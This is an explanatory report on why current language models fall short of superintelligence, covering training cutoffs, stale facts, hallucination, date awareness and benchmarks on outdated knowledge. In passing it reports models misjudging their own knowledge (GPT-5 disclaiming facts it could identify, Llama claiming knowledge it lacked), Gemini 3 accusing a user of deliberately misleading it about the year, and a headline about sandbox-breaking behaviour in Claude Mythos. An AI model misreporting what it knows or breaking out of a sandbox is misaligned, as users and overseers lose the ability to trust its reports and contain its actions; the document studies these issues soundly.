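# How far current generative AI is from superintelligence, judged by whether its facts are current and its advice reliable

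## What would count as superintelligence, and what does a language model know?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or other material on request. Its best-known products, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, run on language models, which developers train on text to predict what comes next and then train further to answer questions and act as an assistant. The training text ends at some date, but people use the model for months or years afterwards, so some of what it learned will no longer be true when somebody asks about it. Many of the companies that build these models also hope to reach superintelligence, an intellect far beyond any human one.

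As of December 2026, AI models have constructed a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down within a finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists this proof among several mathematical results by AI. Yet in July 2026, Anthropic published instructions that require its model Claude Opus 5 to warn users that its answer about who holds a public office may be out of date (*Invites système de Claude Opus 5*, 2026, on the French edition of its site).

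### Superintelligence and general intelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the usual definition in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*: an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The most important part of this definition is "virtually all domains". A chess program greatly exceeds humans at chess, but nobody calls it superintelligent, because it can do nothing else.

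An older paper, *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998), states the demand for breadth more plainly. It requires an intellect that far outdoes the best human minds in "practically every field", and it counts social skills and wisdom among those fields as well as creativity in science. Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no single person can, they are not intellects and do worse than one brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a live conversation with the scientific community. By the same reasoning, a machine that proves theorems better than any mathematician but advises people on their benefits worse than a benefits office clerk falls short in one field. Bostrom did not specify how many such failures "practically" or "virtually" would allow.

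He allowed the intellect to be a digital computer, a network of computers or a dish of brain tissue, conscious or not. So a candidate need not hold every fact in its own memory, and a machine that looks things up quickly and judges the results well could qualify.

Genewein and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, set a standard that is higher in one respect. They describe artificial superintelligence as a system more cognitively capable than large organisations of humans, which Bostrom had excluded as candidates. They also point out that such a system would not be omnipotent. One might add that it would not be omniscient either, because an intellect can far exceed people's and still not know this morning's news until it reads it.

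Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a lower bar than superintelligence, is AI that matches a capable human across most or all cognitive tasks. Definitions vary a good deal, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews the ones forecasters use. OpenAI's charter ties AGI to outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, which leaves unclear which tasks count and what "most" means. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) propose a well-educated adult as the standard and break that adult's abilities into ten testable domains. Others look for a system that forms complex goals and pursues them by methods nobody has specified.

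*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) calls the term "overloaded with varying definitions" and sorts the popular ones into three clusters by whether they stress efficient learning in open-ended settings, human-like cognition or economic value. The choice of definition affects how we judge a model with out-of-date knowledge. A model that learns nothing lasting after its training may still meet an economic definition if a search tool supplies the missing information, but under a learning definition it has a serious defect that the search tool only hides.

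### How a language model comes to know something

Training begins with a very large body of text, which software cuts into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model reads a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then computes a penalty, usually −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that did come next. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.1 if the model gave that token 90%, and about 4.6 if it gave it 1%. The program then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. It repeats this process across the whole body of text.

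Suppose a government pays people who look after a disabled relative a carer's benefit of £80 a week, and many web pages mention this. When a model is trained on sentences that begin "the carer's benefit is £...", it lowers its penalty by giving "80" a high probability. At this stage, the model "knows" the rate only in the sense that it has learned to make this prediction. Its weights contain no table listing the rate and the date somebody last checked it. The penalty depends only on how well the model predicted the text, not on whether the text was true or is still true.

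This first phase, pretraining, produces a program that continues documents. In a second phase, post-training, developers turn it into an assistant by adjusting the same weights towards answers that human or automated graders prefer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists the training data as public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data generated by other models. Anthropic filtered this data and removed duplicates. After pretraining, it trained the model to behave as an assistant in line with a document of values that it calls a constitution.

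A model's weights do not change after release, even when users talk to it or the law changes. Fable 5.1 came out on September 1, 2026 with a stated cutoff (the date at which a developer says a model's training data ends) of June 2026, so it was about two months out of date at release and has fallen further behind every day since. Smaller and cheaper models can lag much more. In July 2026 Anthropic still counted Claude Haiku 4.5 among its current models, although Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists its cutoff as July 2025.

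### The model and the system around it

Hardly anyone uses a model's weights alone. A person who opens an app uses a system made up of the model and whatever text and tools the company has put around it.

The simplest addition is a system prompt, text that the company places before every conversation and the model reads along with the user's question. In the prompt for Opus 5, Anthropic gives the current date and states that the model's reliable knowledge ends in May 2026. It instructs the model to answer as a well-informed person from that month would, to flag anything that newer events may have made out of date, and to point the user to web search. Willison, a programmer who writes about these models, noted when Claude 4 appeared in 2025 that almost every provider already put the date at the start of the prompt.

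Other parts depend on what the user has switched on. Web search lets the system do retrieval, which means fetching documents for the model to answer from. Memory lets it save notes from earlier chats and give them to the model in later ones. Neither feature changes the model's weights, so the new information has to be included in the text the model reads each time. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, asked Fable 5.1 where a rule missing from its published prompt had come from. The reply described further blocks for memory, past chats and web search, which the app adds according to the session's settings.

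A model's account of its own set-up is weak evidence, but Anthropic's account agrees with it. Anthropic explains in *System prompts* that, for current models, it publishes the version used in some chats with web search turned off, but not the versions used in chats with search turned on. It adds that its updates to these prompts do not apply to the API, through which other people's software sends requests to the model. A researcher who tests Claude through the API is therefore testing something different from what app users get. The model may have no way to learn today's date unless the researcher supplies it.

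Two products can also use the same model weights. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic has Fable block risky requests in biology and computer security, and relaxes some of those blocks in Mythos for vetted users. The current pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, works the same way. When Fable 5.2 blocks a request, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic has another model answer it, Opus 4.8 for security and Opus 5 for biology. The training data of Opus 4.8 ends in January 2026, so a person who chooses the newest model may have a blocked security request answered by one whose knowledge stops most of a year ago.

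The complaint that "AI does not know X" is therefore ambiguous. It may mean that the model's weights lack the fact, which the next model or a search tool could fix. It may also mean that a whole system had search available but didn't use it or misread the results, which is harder to excuse. Bostrom's definition allows for networks of computers, so the whole system is the fairer candidate for superintelligence.

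### Four ways an answer can fail

In the carer's benefit example, the government raises the payment from £80 to £84 a week in April. In November, somebody asks an AI model how much it is.

The model may never have learned about the benefit, perhaps because it began after the training data ended or is a small local supplement that few web pages mention. The model should then say "I don't know" or search. For example, Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12, 2026 to comply with US export controls, and restored it on July 1. Opus 5 could not have learned this in training because its knowledge ends in May, so Anthropic put the dates in the system prompt. Willison remarked that the notice is there to keep the model from giving wrong answers about the suspension.

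If the model answers "£80", it has produced a stale fact, a statement that was true when somebody wrote the training text but no longer is. Stale facts fail on factual currency, which is whether an answer is still true on the day the model gives it. They are easy to miss because old web pages will confirm them, and they can do harm. For example, a person in distress who is given the number of the eating disorder helpline once run by the charity NEDA will not reach anyone, because that helpline has permanently closed. In the Opus 5 prompt, Anthropic directs the model to send people with eating disorders to the National Alliance for Eating Disorders helpline instead.

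A model with a late training cutoff may still get recent facts wrong. The prompt for Claude 4.6 included a sentence stating that Donald Trump was president and had taken office in January 2025. Willison explains that the model would otherwise have denied this, because of its cutoff and because it had learned that Trump falsely claimed to have won the 2020 election. Yet the training data for the 4.6 models ran to August 2025, seven months past the inauguration. Either the newer text had not outweighed the older, or Anthropic kept the sentence as a precaution when it was no longer needed. Anthropic dropped the sentence with Opus 4.7, whose cutoff was January 2026.

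Now suppose the model answers "£92", a rate the benefit has never had. This is a hallucination, a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. Models produce such answers easily because their training text contains countless sentences in which a sum of money follows the name of a benefit, and some sum will always come out as the likeliest. When a model lacks a fact, it often hallucinates one instead of abstaining. Looking up last year's rates usually helps to tell an invented figure from a stale one, since they will include "£80" but not "£92".

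Developers can train a model to abstain more, but it then withholds some correct answers. In tests of factual questions without search, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower, by less than the margin of error. Someone who wants a benefit rate would probably prefer Mythos 5, while someone looking for leads to check might choose Mythos 5.1.

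Lastly, the correct answer, "£84", may still mislead the person who asked. She may earn too much to qualify, draw a pension that the office deducts from the benefit, or live in a region with its own rate. Neither newer training data nor a search for the current rate would help, because the missing facts are about her. Saved memories might contain them, though these can also become outdated, for instance when she changes jobs. Otherwise the model has to ask. For legal and financial questions, Anthropic instructs Opus 5 to provide the facts people need to make their own decisions and to hold back from confident recommendations, which leaves users to work out much of how those facts apply to them. It also tells the model to attempt an answer to an ambiguous question before asking for clarification, and to ask no more than one question per reply. So the model will probably tell her £84 before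 it asks about her earnings, and it may not ask at all.

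## Can a model tell what date it is and where its knowledge ends?

A model asked about the carer's benefit in November could avoid the outdated answer of £80 if it could work out that it is November and that its knowledge of benefit rates ends before the April rise. Its weights give it no direct way to do either, because they contain no clock and the stated cutoff describes the developer's files. The model can state its cutoff date only if its training text or prompt includes it.

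### Why there is no single cutoff

The stated cutoff is the date of the newest training text, and most of the text is far older. Suppose the data ends in June, two months after the benefit went up. By then a few pages give the new rate of £84, while a year's worth of pages give the old rate of £80, and most of those are still online. People also keep writing about events such as elections for years, so the web always holds less about the last few months than it eventually will. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, counted how often each year appears after the word "In" in the pretraining text of OLMo 2, an open model whose data runs to December 2023. The most common year was 2008 in the large web collection used at the start of pretraining, and 2010 in the smaller curated one used at the end.

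To allow for thin coverage of recent events, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lists a "reliable knowledge cutoff" alongside the training data cutoff. A model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable up to this date. For Claude Haiku 4.5 it is February 2025, five months before the training data ends. For Fable 5.1 both dates are June 2026, and Anthropic gives June 2026 for all its newest models, from Fable 5.2 to Haiku 5.5. The gap may have closed, but Anthropic doesn't describe how it arrived at the dates.

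Much training text comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that regularly copies a large part of the web, and every new copy includes pages that nobody has updated for years. Developers remove duplicates, but according to Ai2, the institute behind the OLMo models, this can make it hard to see which versions survive. The software often keeps both a 2019 and a 2023 version of a Wikipedia article because they differ enough, and other websites host their own copies.

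*Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) measured the effective cutoffs of open models of the time. Broadly, an effective cutoff is the date at which a model's demonstrated knowledge of a subject ends. The paper defines it for a particular resource, such as Wikipedia, as the date of the version that the model matches most closely. The researchers collected monthly versions of about 5,000 of the most edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023, and ran the first 512 tokens of each version through the models. They then calculated the perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the model's average penalty per token. For example, a model that gave every correct token a probability of 25% would have a perplexity of 4. Lower perplexity means a closer match, so the month with the lowest perplexity is the effective cutoff.

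Pythia, GPT-J and GPT-Neo, which all learned from a collection called the Pile, best matched Wikipedia articles from around March 2020, the date of the Pile's copy of Wikipedia. Some newer models best matched articles that were years older than their latest training data. RedPajama's training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the model best matched articles from 2019. Falcon-RW's developers left out wikipedia.org and used web pages up to February 2023, but copies of articles on other sites got in, and the model best matched versions from around January 2020. Larger and smaller versions of Pythia best matched articles from the same date, so a bigger model would not have solved the problem.

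When Cheng and colleagues applied the method to New York Times articles, which change little after publication, it correctly placed the cutoff in early 2020, though they could only check models whose web data ended by then. The lag therefore seems to affect mainly texts that people keep revising, such as laws, benefit rates and lists of office-holders. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a person who asks a model with an advertised cutoff of 2023 for tax advice, without realising that its knowledge of the tax code ends in 2022.

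Models are trained in stages, and a developer may add newer text on selected subjects in the later stages, so a model's knowledge may end later on those subjects than on others. Some of the training data also comes from other models, as Anthropic (2026) notes for Claude Sonnet 5.5, and those models have their own cutoffs.

### Finding the cutoff by asking questions

Perplexity tests need the probability a model assigns to each token, which many commercial services do not supply. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked models questions instead. They had a language model draft about 8,400 questions from news reports of 2021 to 2025, then picked 1,713 by hand, about seven for each week. They kept questions that nobody could have answered before the event, such as the date of the actor Adan Canto's death, and rejected most questions about scheduled events.

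The prompt instructed each model to write "I don't know" if it did not know the answer. A grading model scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 against the correct one, and its scores agreed closely with those of two human graders. A statistical procedure then searched for changepoints, which are dates when the average score shifts abruptly and stays at its new level. The procedure can find any number of changepoints, so it does not require a model's knowledge to end on a single day.

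Grok 4 came close to showing a single drop at its stated cutoff. Its average score was about 1.7 until late 2024, then collapsed around the November 2024 cutoff stated by xAI. Claude Sonnet 4's score dropped twice. It averaged 1.25 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 after that, while the share of questions it declined rose from 29% to 47% and then 95%. Anthropic's stated cutoff of January 2025 fits the second drop but does not show that coverage thins out almost two years earlier.

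Pęzik and colleagues suggest that partial cutoffs like these reflect separate phases of training. This may be right, but at least eleven of the models they tested, from nine developers, have a changepoint dated 19 or 26 February 2023. Nine companies are unlikely to have all finished a phase of training in the same fortnight, so a shared cause seems more likely. Perhaps the questions get harder from that month on, or the web archives began to miss some of the news. This doubt does not affect the drops at the end of each model's knowledge, because those fall on different dates.

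Google provides firmer evidence that a model's cutoff can differ by subject. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) gives a cutoff of March 2026 but warns that in some domains the model's knowledge may stop fourteen months earlier, at January 2025, like the rest of the Gemini 3 family. *Gemini 3.7 Flash* has the same warning, while *Gemini 3.6 Flash* gives March 2026 without it. The wording suggests that Google updated an older base on selected subjects. The warning does not name those subjects, so a person asking about a benefit rate cannot tell which date applies.

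### What year does a model take it to be?

In November 2025, a day before Google released Gemini 3, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried to get the model to acknowledge that the year was 2025. Its pretraining data went only through 2024, and it initially had no internet connection. According to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*, its responses maintained that the year was still 2024 and suggested that Karpathy was deliberately misleading it. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that once the model could search the web, its responses acknowledged the date and included an apology.

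Another early user found the same thing in ordinary work. In *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a newsletter writer describes asking Gemini 3 Pro to edit nonfiction about recent events. The model's reasoning summary called the text "a purely fictional scenario with 2025 as the date".

These replies are odd but understandable. In text written up to 2024, a passage that treats 2025 as the present is usually fiction or forecast, and a user's claim about the date is weak evidence against all that text. Even so, a model with no date in its prompt should assume that time has passed since its training data ends. Anthropic will not retire Fable 5.1 before September 2027, more than a year after its cutoff, so "probably the following year" would often be a better guess than the year its data ends.

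Van Adrichem and colleagues distinguish a model's declarative year, which it gives when asked, from its associative year, which shows in its choice of verb tense. This distinction helps explain why a model can accept a date in words and still lean towards an older one.

To find the associative year, they gave models openings such as "In 1960 there" and compared the probability of a past form ("was" or "were") with that of a present or future form ("is", "are" or "will"). They repeated this for the years from 1950 to 2050 and took the earliest year for which the present and future forms were more likely. They tested 13 base models, which have gone through pretraining but no post-training, with training data ending between 2020 and 2023. The associative year missed the end of the training data by 0.85 years on average, while the perplexity method missed it by 2.71 years. The comparison is a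 little unfair because Cheng and colleagues designed their method to find the version a model matches best, which may well be older than its newest data.

Base models do much worse at stating the year when asked. At the end of pretraining, the smallest OLMo 2 model's answers averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years across ten wordings of the question. After fine-tuning on example instructions and answers, it answered 2023 every time.

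The researchers then altered the fine-tuning examples to see what had caused the change. When they removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more, the model settled on 2021. When they added 200 to all the years in the examples, it answered 2223. Fine-tuning the model to follow instructions makes it give one consistent year, and the years in the examples largely determine which one.

By then, the associative year is hard to change because pretraining has fixed it through countless sentences that pair years with tenses. The researchers fine-tuned eight models towards target years between 1988 and 2223, and the associative year reached its target in only one. Putting the date in the prompt worked even less well. They trained a model on system prompts that named the current year, then gave it every year from 1900 to 2250 as the current year. It gave the right declarative year 94.6%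 of the time, but its associative year matched only 1.7% of the time and always stayed between 2019 and 2030.

Tests of the models' internal workings found a similar split. The choice of tense depends on a pattern that the model computes at the year, much as it retrieves a fact about a named person. The researchers found no single mechanism behind the declarative year, which depended on different parts of the model for different wordings. They could move the associative year by editing the weights, but the declarative year stayed at 2022 or 2023.

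Newer models show some progress. Qwen3.5-27B, from 2026, adopted the prompted year in all of its declarative answers and 53% of its associative ones. No other model in that comparison reached 40% on the latter. Putting the date in the system prompt, as Anthropic and other developers do, is still the obvious remedy, but a model that correctly answers "what year is it?" may still not treat last year as past. The tense test covers only the next word after a short opening, so it is unclear how much the older year affects a full answer.

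### Does a model know how far its knowledge reaches?

Even with the right date, a model may misjudge what it knows. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested this because of a problem in finance. Investors may test a model's forecasting with a backtest, in which they ask it to predict past events and compare its answers with what happened. A backtest is worthless if the model learned the outcomes in training, so investors try to prevent this by using only events after the model's stated cutoff, asking the model what it knows, or telling it to answer as of an earlier date.

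To check these safeguards, Qian and colleagues built FinDendro, a set of 2,226 dated facts about the US economy from 1999 to 2026. It has 1,353 monthly figures such as inflation and unemployment, 540 month-end share prices of large companies, and 333 monthly records of whether the Federal Reserve raised, lowered or held its interest rate. They scored answers against the figures published at the time, not later revisions.

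Each fact produces four separate prompts. One fact is the US inflation rate for June 2023, with the options 2.8%, 3.0% (the correct answer), 3.2% and 3.4%.

- The value prompt simply asks for the rate.
- The recall prompt asks the model to remember it. Each rate appears twice, once with "I know this value" and once with "I do not know this value" and a best guess, which makes eight options.
- The predict prompt asks for a prediction. Its eight options pair each rate with a claim to know the outcome already or not to know it.
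- The dated prompt repeats the predict prompt but tells the model to assume that today is May 31, 2023.

Qian and colleagues left figures that had barely moved since the previous month out of the accuracy score, because a model could get them right by repeating the old figure instead of recalling the new one. The June 2023 question stays in because inflation had been 4.0% in May and the option nearest to that, 3.4%, is wrong. The exclusions left 1,007 numerical facts with four options each, plus the 333 interest-rate facts with three. A model choosing at random would score (1,007 × ¼ + 333 × ⅓) ÷ 1,340, or about 0.27. "Unchanged" is correct for 78% of the interest-rate facts, so the researchers gave the three outcomes equal weight to avoid rewarding a model that always chose it.

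They also estimated when each model's knowledge ends, using the last quarter in which its accuracy stayed above the midpoint between chance and its accuracy on facts from 2015 to 2020. If chance is 27% and a model got 77% of the older facts right, the threshold would be 52%. The separate end date for a model's claims of knowledge is the last quarter in which it claimed knowledge at more than half its 2015–2020 rate.

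| Model | Correct | Claimed to know | Correct when it disclaimed | Knowledge ends | Claims end | Stated cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 61% | Q3 2024 | Q3 2024 | Sept 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 48% | Q3 2024 | Q4 2024 | none published |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 34% | Q1 2023 | Q2 2023 | Oct 2023 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43% | 48% | 29% | Q2 2021 | Q1 2023 | Dec 2023 |

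GPT-5 judged well where its knowledge ended but understated how much it knew from before then. It got 76% of the facts right while claiming to know only 38%, and it was right on 61% of those it marked as unknown. The 38% covers all 2,226 facts and the 76% covers a slightly different set, but the gap remains when the same set is used for both. Among the scored facts from before its knowledge ended, GPT-5 marked 46% as unknown and got 75% of those right. For instance, it marked Intel's closing price for January 2021 as unknown but correctly guessed $55.51.

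The disclaimer may not have been false. A person who could not state Intel's closing price might fairly say "I don't know" and still recognise it among four options. The results by type of fact support this reading. GPT-5 got 59% of share prices right but claimed to know only 5%, whereas all four models' claims about interest-rate decisions were much closer to their accuracy. The disclaimers also carried some information, since GPT-5 was right on 95% of the facts it did claim to know. But the investor's backtest fails whether the model recalls the answer or only recognises it.

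Llama-3.3-70B made the opposite mistake. Its accuracy fell to chance after the second quarter of 2021, but it kept claiming knowledge until the first quarter of 2023, seven quarters later. Such estimates can depend on the threshold used. When Qian and colleagues lowered theirs, Llama's gap stayed at six or seven quarters, while GPT-4o's grew from one quarter to six. Two small Qwen models overclaimed even more, claiming to know roughly 70% of the facts but getting 36–37% right.

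Despite its early end date, Llama knew some news from 2022. Pęzik and colleagues found that it answered questions about news up to early 2023 fairly well, and that its accuracy did not drop to its final level until September of that year. A major news story appears in thousands of articles, but the yen exchange rate for one month appears in few, so a model may retain the story and not the figure. Llama's effective cutoff for monthly financial figures was about two years earlier than its cutoff for news.

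Telling a model to answer as of a past date changed how often it claimed to know the outcome but hardly affected its accuracy. With the dated prompt, GPT-5's claims to know the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy went from 76% to 75%. Llama's claims fell from 63% to zero with no change in accuracy. DeepSeek-V3.2's claims rose instead, from 37% to 46%, but its accuracy hardly moved either. A model told that "today is May 31, 2023" ought to disclaim knowledge of June, but it still picks June's figure. An investor would see GPT-5 "predictions" that were 82% correct before its knowledge ended and 39% correct afterwards. *ExAnte* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found the same kind of leak in other tasks, including question answering and Wikipedia-style descriptions of events.

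These tests all used older models. GPT-4o and Llama-3.3 date from 2024, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 from 2025, and the newest model in FinDendro is the small Qwen3.5-9B from February 2026. There seems to be no published test of this kind for the leading models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2. The gap between GPT-5 and Llama suggests that newer models may be better at judging where their knowledge ends, but two models are not enough to establish a trend.

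### What a model's own cutoff date is worth

Pęzik and colleagues also asked each model for its cutoff and compared the reply with the developer's published date. Of the 23 models with a published date, six gave the same date and seventeen gave an earlier one. Claude Sonnet 4's answer was nine months early and Grok 4's about a year. GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021, although OpenAI's date was July 2024 and the test put the end of its knowledge at September 2023.

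A model that wrongly gives September 2021 as its cutoff is probably repeating the cutoff of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. When a developer trains a new model, the web contains plenty of text about older models' cutoffs and almost none about the new one's. Without other information, the new model is most likely to give an older model's cutoff. Post-training can correct this, which may be why GPT-5's answer of October 2024 was only a month off in the FinDendro tests.

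A system prompt can also correct it, but then the model is only repeating its developer's statement. The answer may change even within one conversation. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) tells the model that users can switch models partway through, so earlier messages giving a different cutoff may be accurate.

A model's own statement of its cutoff is therefore about as reliable as its source. If the developer supplied the date, it shows roughly when the training data stops, and the user should assume that the model has no later information except from its prompt or a search. If the developer did not supply it, the true cutoff may be a year or more later than the stated one. Either way, the date does not show that the model's information on tax law or benefit rates is current up to that point. Dated questions on the subject itself are a better guide, and they are easy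 to run because FinDendro needs only a one-letter answer to each prompt.

This matters even for a system that can search the web, because the system still has to decide when to search. If that decision relied on the models' claims in FinDendro, GPT-5 would look up prices it could already identify, while Llama would skip searches it needed and present wrong answers as fact.

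## Can a model tell that a fact has gone out of date, and can it be updated?

A model's training cutoff date doesn't show which of its facts have changed since. For example, the old carer's benefit rate is wrong in November, but the boiling point of water from the same training text is still right. A model that answers from memory can treat these facts differently only if something in its weights distinguishes them.

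### Why an expired fact looks like any other

Training penalises a model only for mispredicting text, whether or not the text is still true. If the government raises a benefit from £80, pages written before the change usually still give the old figure, and nothing in the training objective marks them as out of date.

The model can still learn that some things change. Phrases such as "from April" and "the former prime minister" are common enough for it to learn that benefit rates rise in spring and that people leave office. But when somebody asks about a particular fact, the model has to apply these patterns to it.

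Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Static Models, Dynamic World*, a survey for the computational linguistics conference ACL, sort questions about time by whether a model can reach the premises and the answer from its weights. This gives four kinds of question, which the carer's benefit can illustrate:

- **Internal reasoning:** "Was the rate higher in 2022 than in 2020?" The model may have learned everything it needs.
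- **Answer recency:** "How much is the benefit?" The answer may have changed since training.
- **Premise anchoring:** "What was the rate two years ago?" The model needs today's date, even if it has learned every past rate.
- **World indeterminacy:** "What will the rate be in 2040?" Nobody knows yet.

Putting the date in the prompt helps a model interpret phrases like "two years ago", but answering a question about the current rate requires new information. Such a question has the same form as one about the boiling point of water, so the model has to infer that the answer might have changed.

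### Signs of change inside the model

In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (originally titled *The Geometry of Forgetting*), Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) looked for a sign of outdated facts in models' activations, the numbers a model computes while producing an answer. They wrote 3,511 questions about who headed a government, coached a team, chaired an organisation or owned a company in a given year between 2010 and 2026. They took the holders of each position and their dates from Wikidata, a public database.

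These timelines let the researchers sort answers into five temporal knowledge states. The examples below come from a small Llama 2 model whose training data ends in September 2022.

| State | Question | Model's answer | Correct answer | Changed since cutoff? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable-correct | Who chaired the Bank of England in 2014? | Carney | Carney | No |
| Anachronism | Who owned Dynabook in 2020? | Toshiba | Sharp | No |
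| Obsolete-current | Who governed Pennsylvania in 2024? | Wolf | Shapiro | Yes |
| Stale-recall | Who coaches PSG in 2026? | Tuchel | Luis Enrique | Yes |
| Confabulation | Who coaches NK Lokomotiva in 2026? | Bilić | Jelavić | Yes |

Wolf was still governor when the training data ended, so that answer is out of date in the same way as "£80". The model named Tuchel even though he had left PSG before its training data ended. Bilić appears nowhere in the club's timeline, so that answer is a hallucination. Hallucinations were the most common error on changed facts, making up 52% to 86% of wrong answers in the six models tested. All six models were small, and few people could name the coach of NK Lokomotiva.

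The researchers then trained probes, small classifiers that take a model's activations as input, to separate changed facts from unchanged ones. They tested each probe on facts that were not in its training data. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen changed fact a higher score than a randomly chosen unchanged one, so random guessing scores 0.5.

The probes first scored 0.94 to 0.98, but the year in the question could account for part of that, because only questions about years after the cutoff can involve a changed fact. When the researchers used only questions about those later years, the scores fell to between 0.83 and 0.95. Methods based on the model's confidence, or on internal signs of uncertainty or error, averaged 0.49 to 0.57. One confidence filter missed 55% of the stale-recall answers, and the model's confidence was higher for 31% of them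 than for its typical correct answer.

A model can't have learned of a change that happened after its training, so the probe is more likely picking up how changeable the fact is. When Elbadry and colleagues amplified the pattern inside the models, the outdated name became less likely and the current holder's score usually rose. They concluded that the pattern reflects competition between possible names and is not specific to staleness. A guess based only on the position and the year might also do fairly well, because coaches change more often than owners, and none of the methods they compared tests that guess on its own.

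In a further test, the researchers gave pairs of models identical questions about facts that had changed between the two models' cutoffs. The probe for the model with the earlier cutoff gave the higher score at least 97.5% of the time. The wording of the questions can't explain this difference, but the training labels may account for some of it, because each model had its own probe, trained on labels based on that model's cutoff.

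The signal hardly affects the models' answers. When the researchers removed it, Llama 2 gave the same answer in all 300 cases, and three other models changed 4% to 9% of theirs. A developer could instead use the signal to start a web search whenever the probe's score is high. Elbadry and colleagues report that this is about as accurate as searching when the model is uncertain, and takes fewer searches. The method requires access to the model's activations, and nobody has yet shown that the result holds for models much larger than these, which had 2 to 9 billion weights.

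### When the prompt describes the wrong period

A model may also have to notice that a text in its prompt is about a different time from the question. Zhu, Liao and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on this in *EvolveBench*. One question was who was US president on 11 July 2007, and the prompt included a paragraph about Donald Trump's election in November 2024.

GPT-4o correctly answered 72% of questions about a specific date when given no paragraph to read, 57% when given one from after that date, and 62% when given an outdated one. The outdated paragraphs came with questions about 31 December 2024, more than a year after GPT-4o's stated cutoff, so its training data may not have included some of those answers. The smaller Phi-4 fell from 48% to 10% when the paragraph was too recent, and in 78% of cases it gave the name from the paragraph. Dates in the too-recent paragraphs helped a little,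 since GPT-4o's score dropped from 57% to 46% when the researchers removed them. Outdated pages found by a search tool create the same problem.

Users sometimes need older information rather than the newest. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) presents a test of 312 questions on German statutes, and legal experts checked the questions. The test covers two opposite errors: applying a rule that parliament has since replaced, and preferring the newer rule when the older one governs the case. To avoid both, a model needs to know when each rule applied as well as which one is the latest.

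### Outdated medical knowledge

Medicine is a good field for studying outdated facts, because professional bodies revise their guidelines and date each version. *Do Knowledge Cutoffs Drive Clinical Accuracy?* compares the August 2021 and June 2023 versions of the COVID-19 guideline from the Infectious Diseases Society of America. The researchers turned the differences into 363 multiple-choice questions and gave them to GPT and Llama models under identical conditions.

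GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama 2 13B, whose training data ends before June 2023, did much worse than models with later cutoffs. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B all scored above 90%. The researchers attribute the gap to the dates of the training data, but the models with later cutoffs are also generally more capable. All the questions were about advice that had changed, and including questions about unchanged advice would have helped to separate the two explanations. COVID-19 guidance also got far more coverage than most medical advice, so these scores are probably close to the best case.

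*Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) covered much more of medicine. Its 16,501 questions come from systematic reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that pools the evidence on medical questions and updates many of its reviews. Each question has one of three verdicts: supported, refuted or not enough information. For example, a 2011 review found too little evidence on whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeat urinary infections in children, and a 2019 update found that they may help. The verdict had changed for 512 of the 1,535 questions that Cochrane had reviewed more than once.

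On those 512 questions, the eight models gave the outdated verdict 32% to 41% of the time, and six of them matched the old verdicts slightly better than the new ones. A model choosing at random among the three verdicts would pick the outdated one 33% of the time, and the models' scores on the latest verdicts were also about what guessing would produce. A tendency to favour one verdict could also skew the comparison, since 43% of the newest verdicts are "supported", compared with 30% of the old ones. These figures show that the models didn't know the current verdicts, but they are weak evidence that the models had memorised the old ones.

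The models' explanations and training text provide better evidence. Vladika and colleagues read many of the explanations and found that outdated references were the most common reason for a wrong verdict. They also searched OLMo 2's training text for the title of every review, and the number of matches fell almost steadily from the oldest reviews to the newest. Citations and news stories about an old review stay online after Cochrane replaces it.

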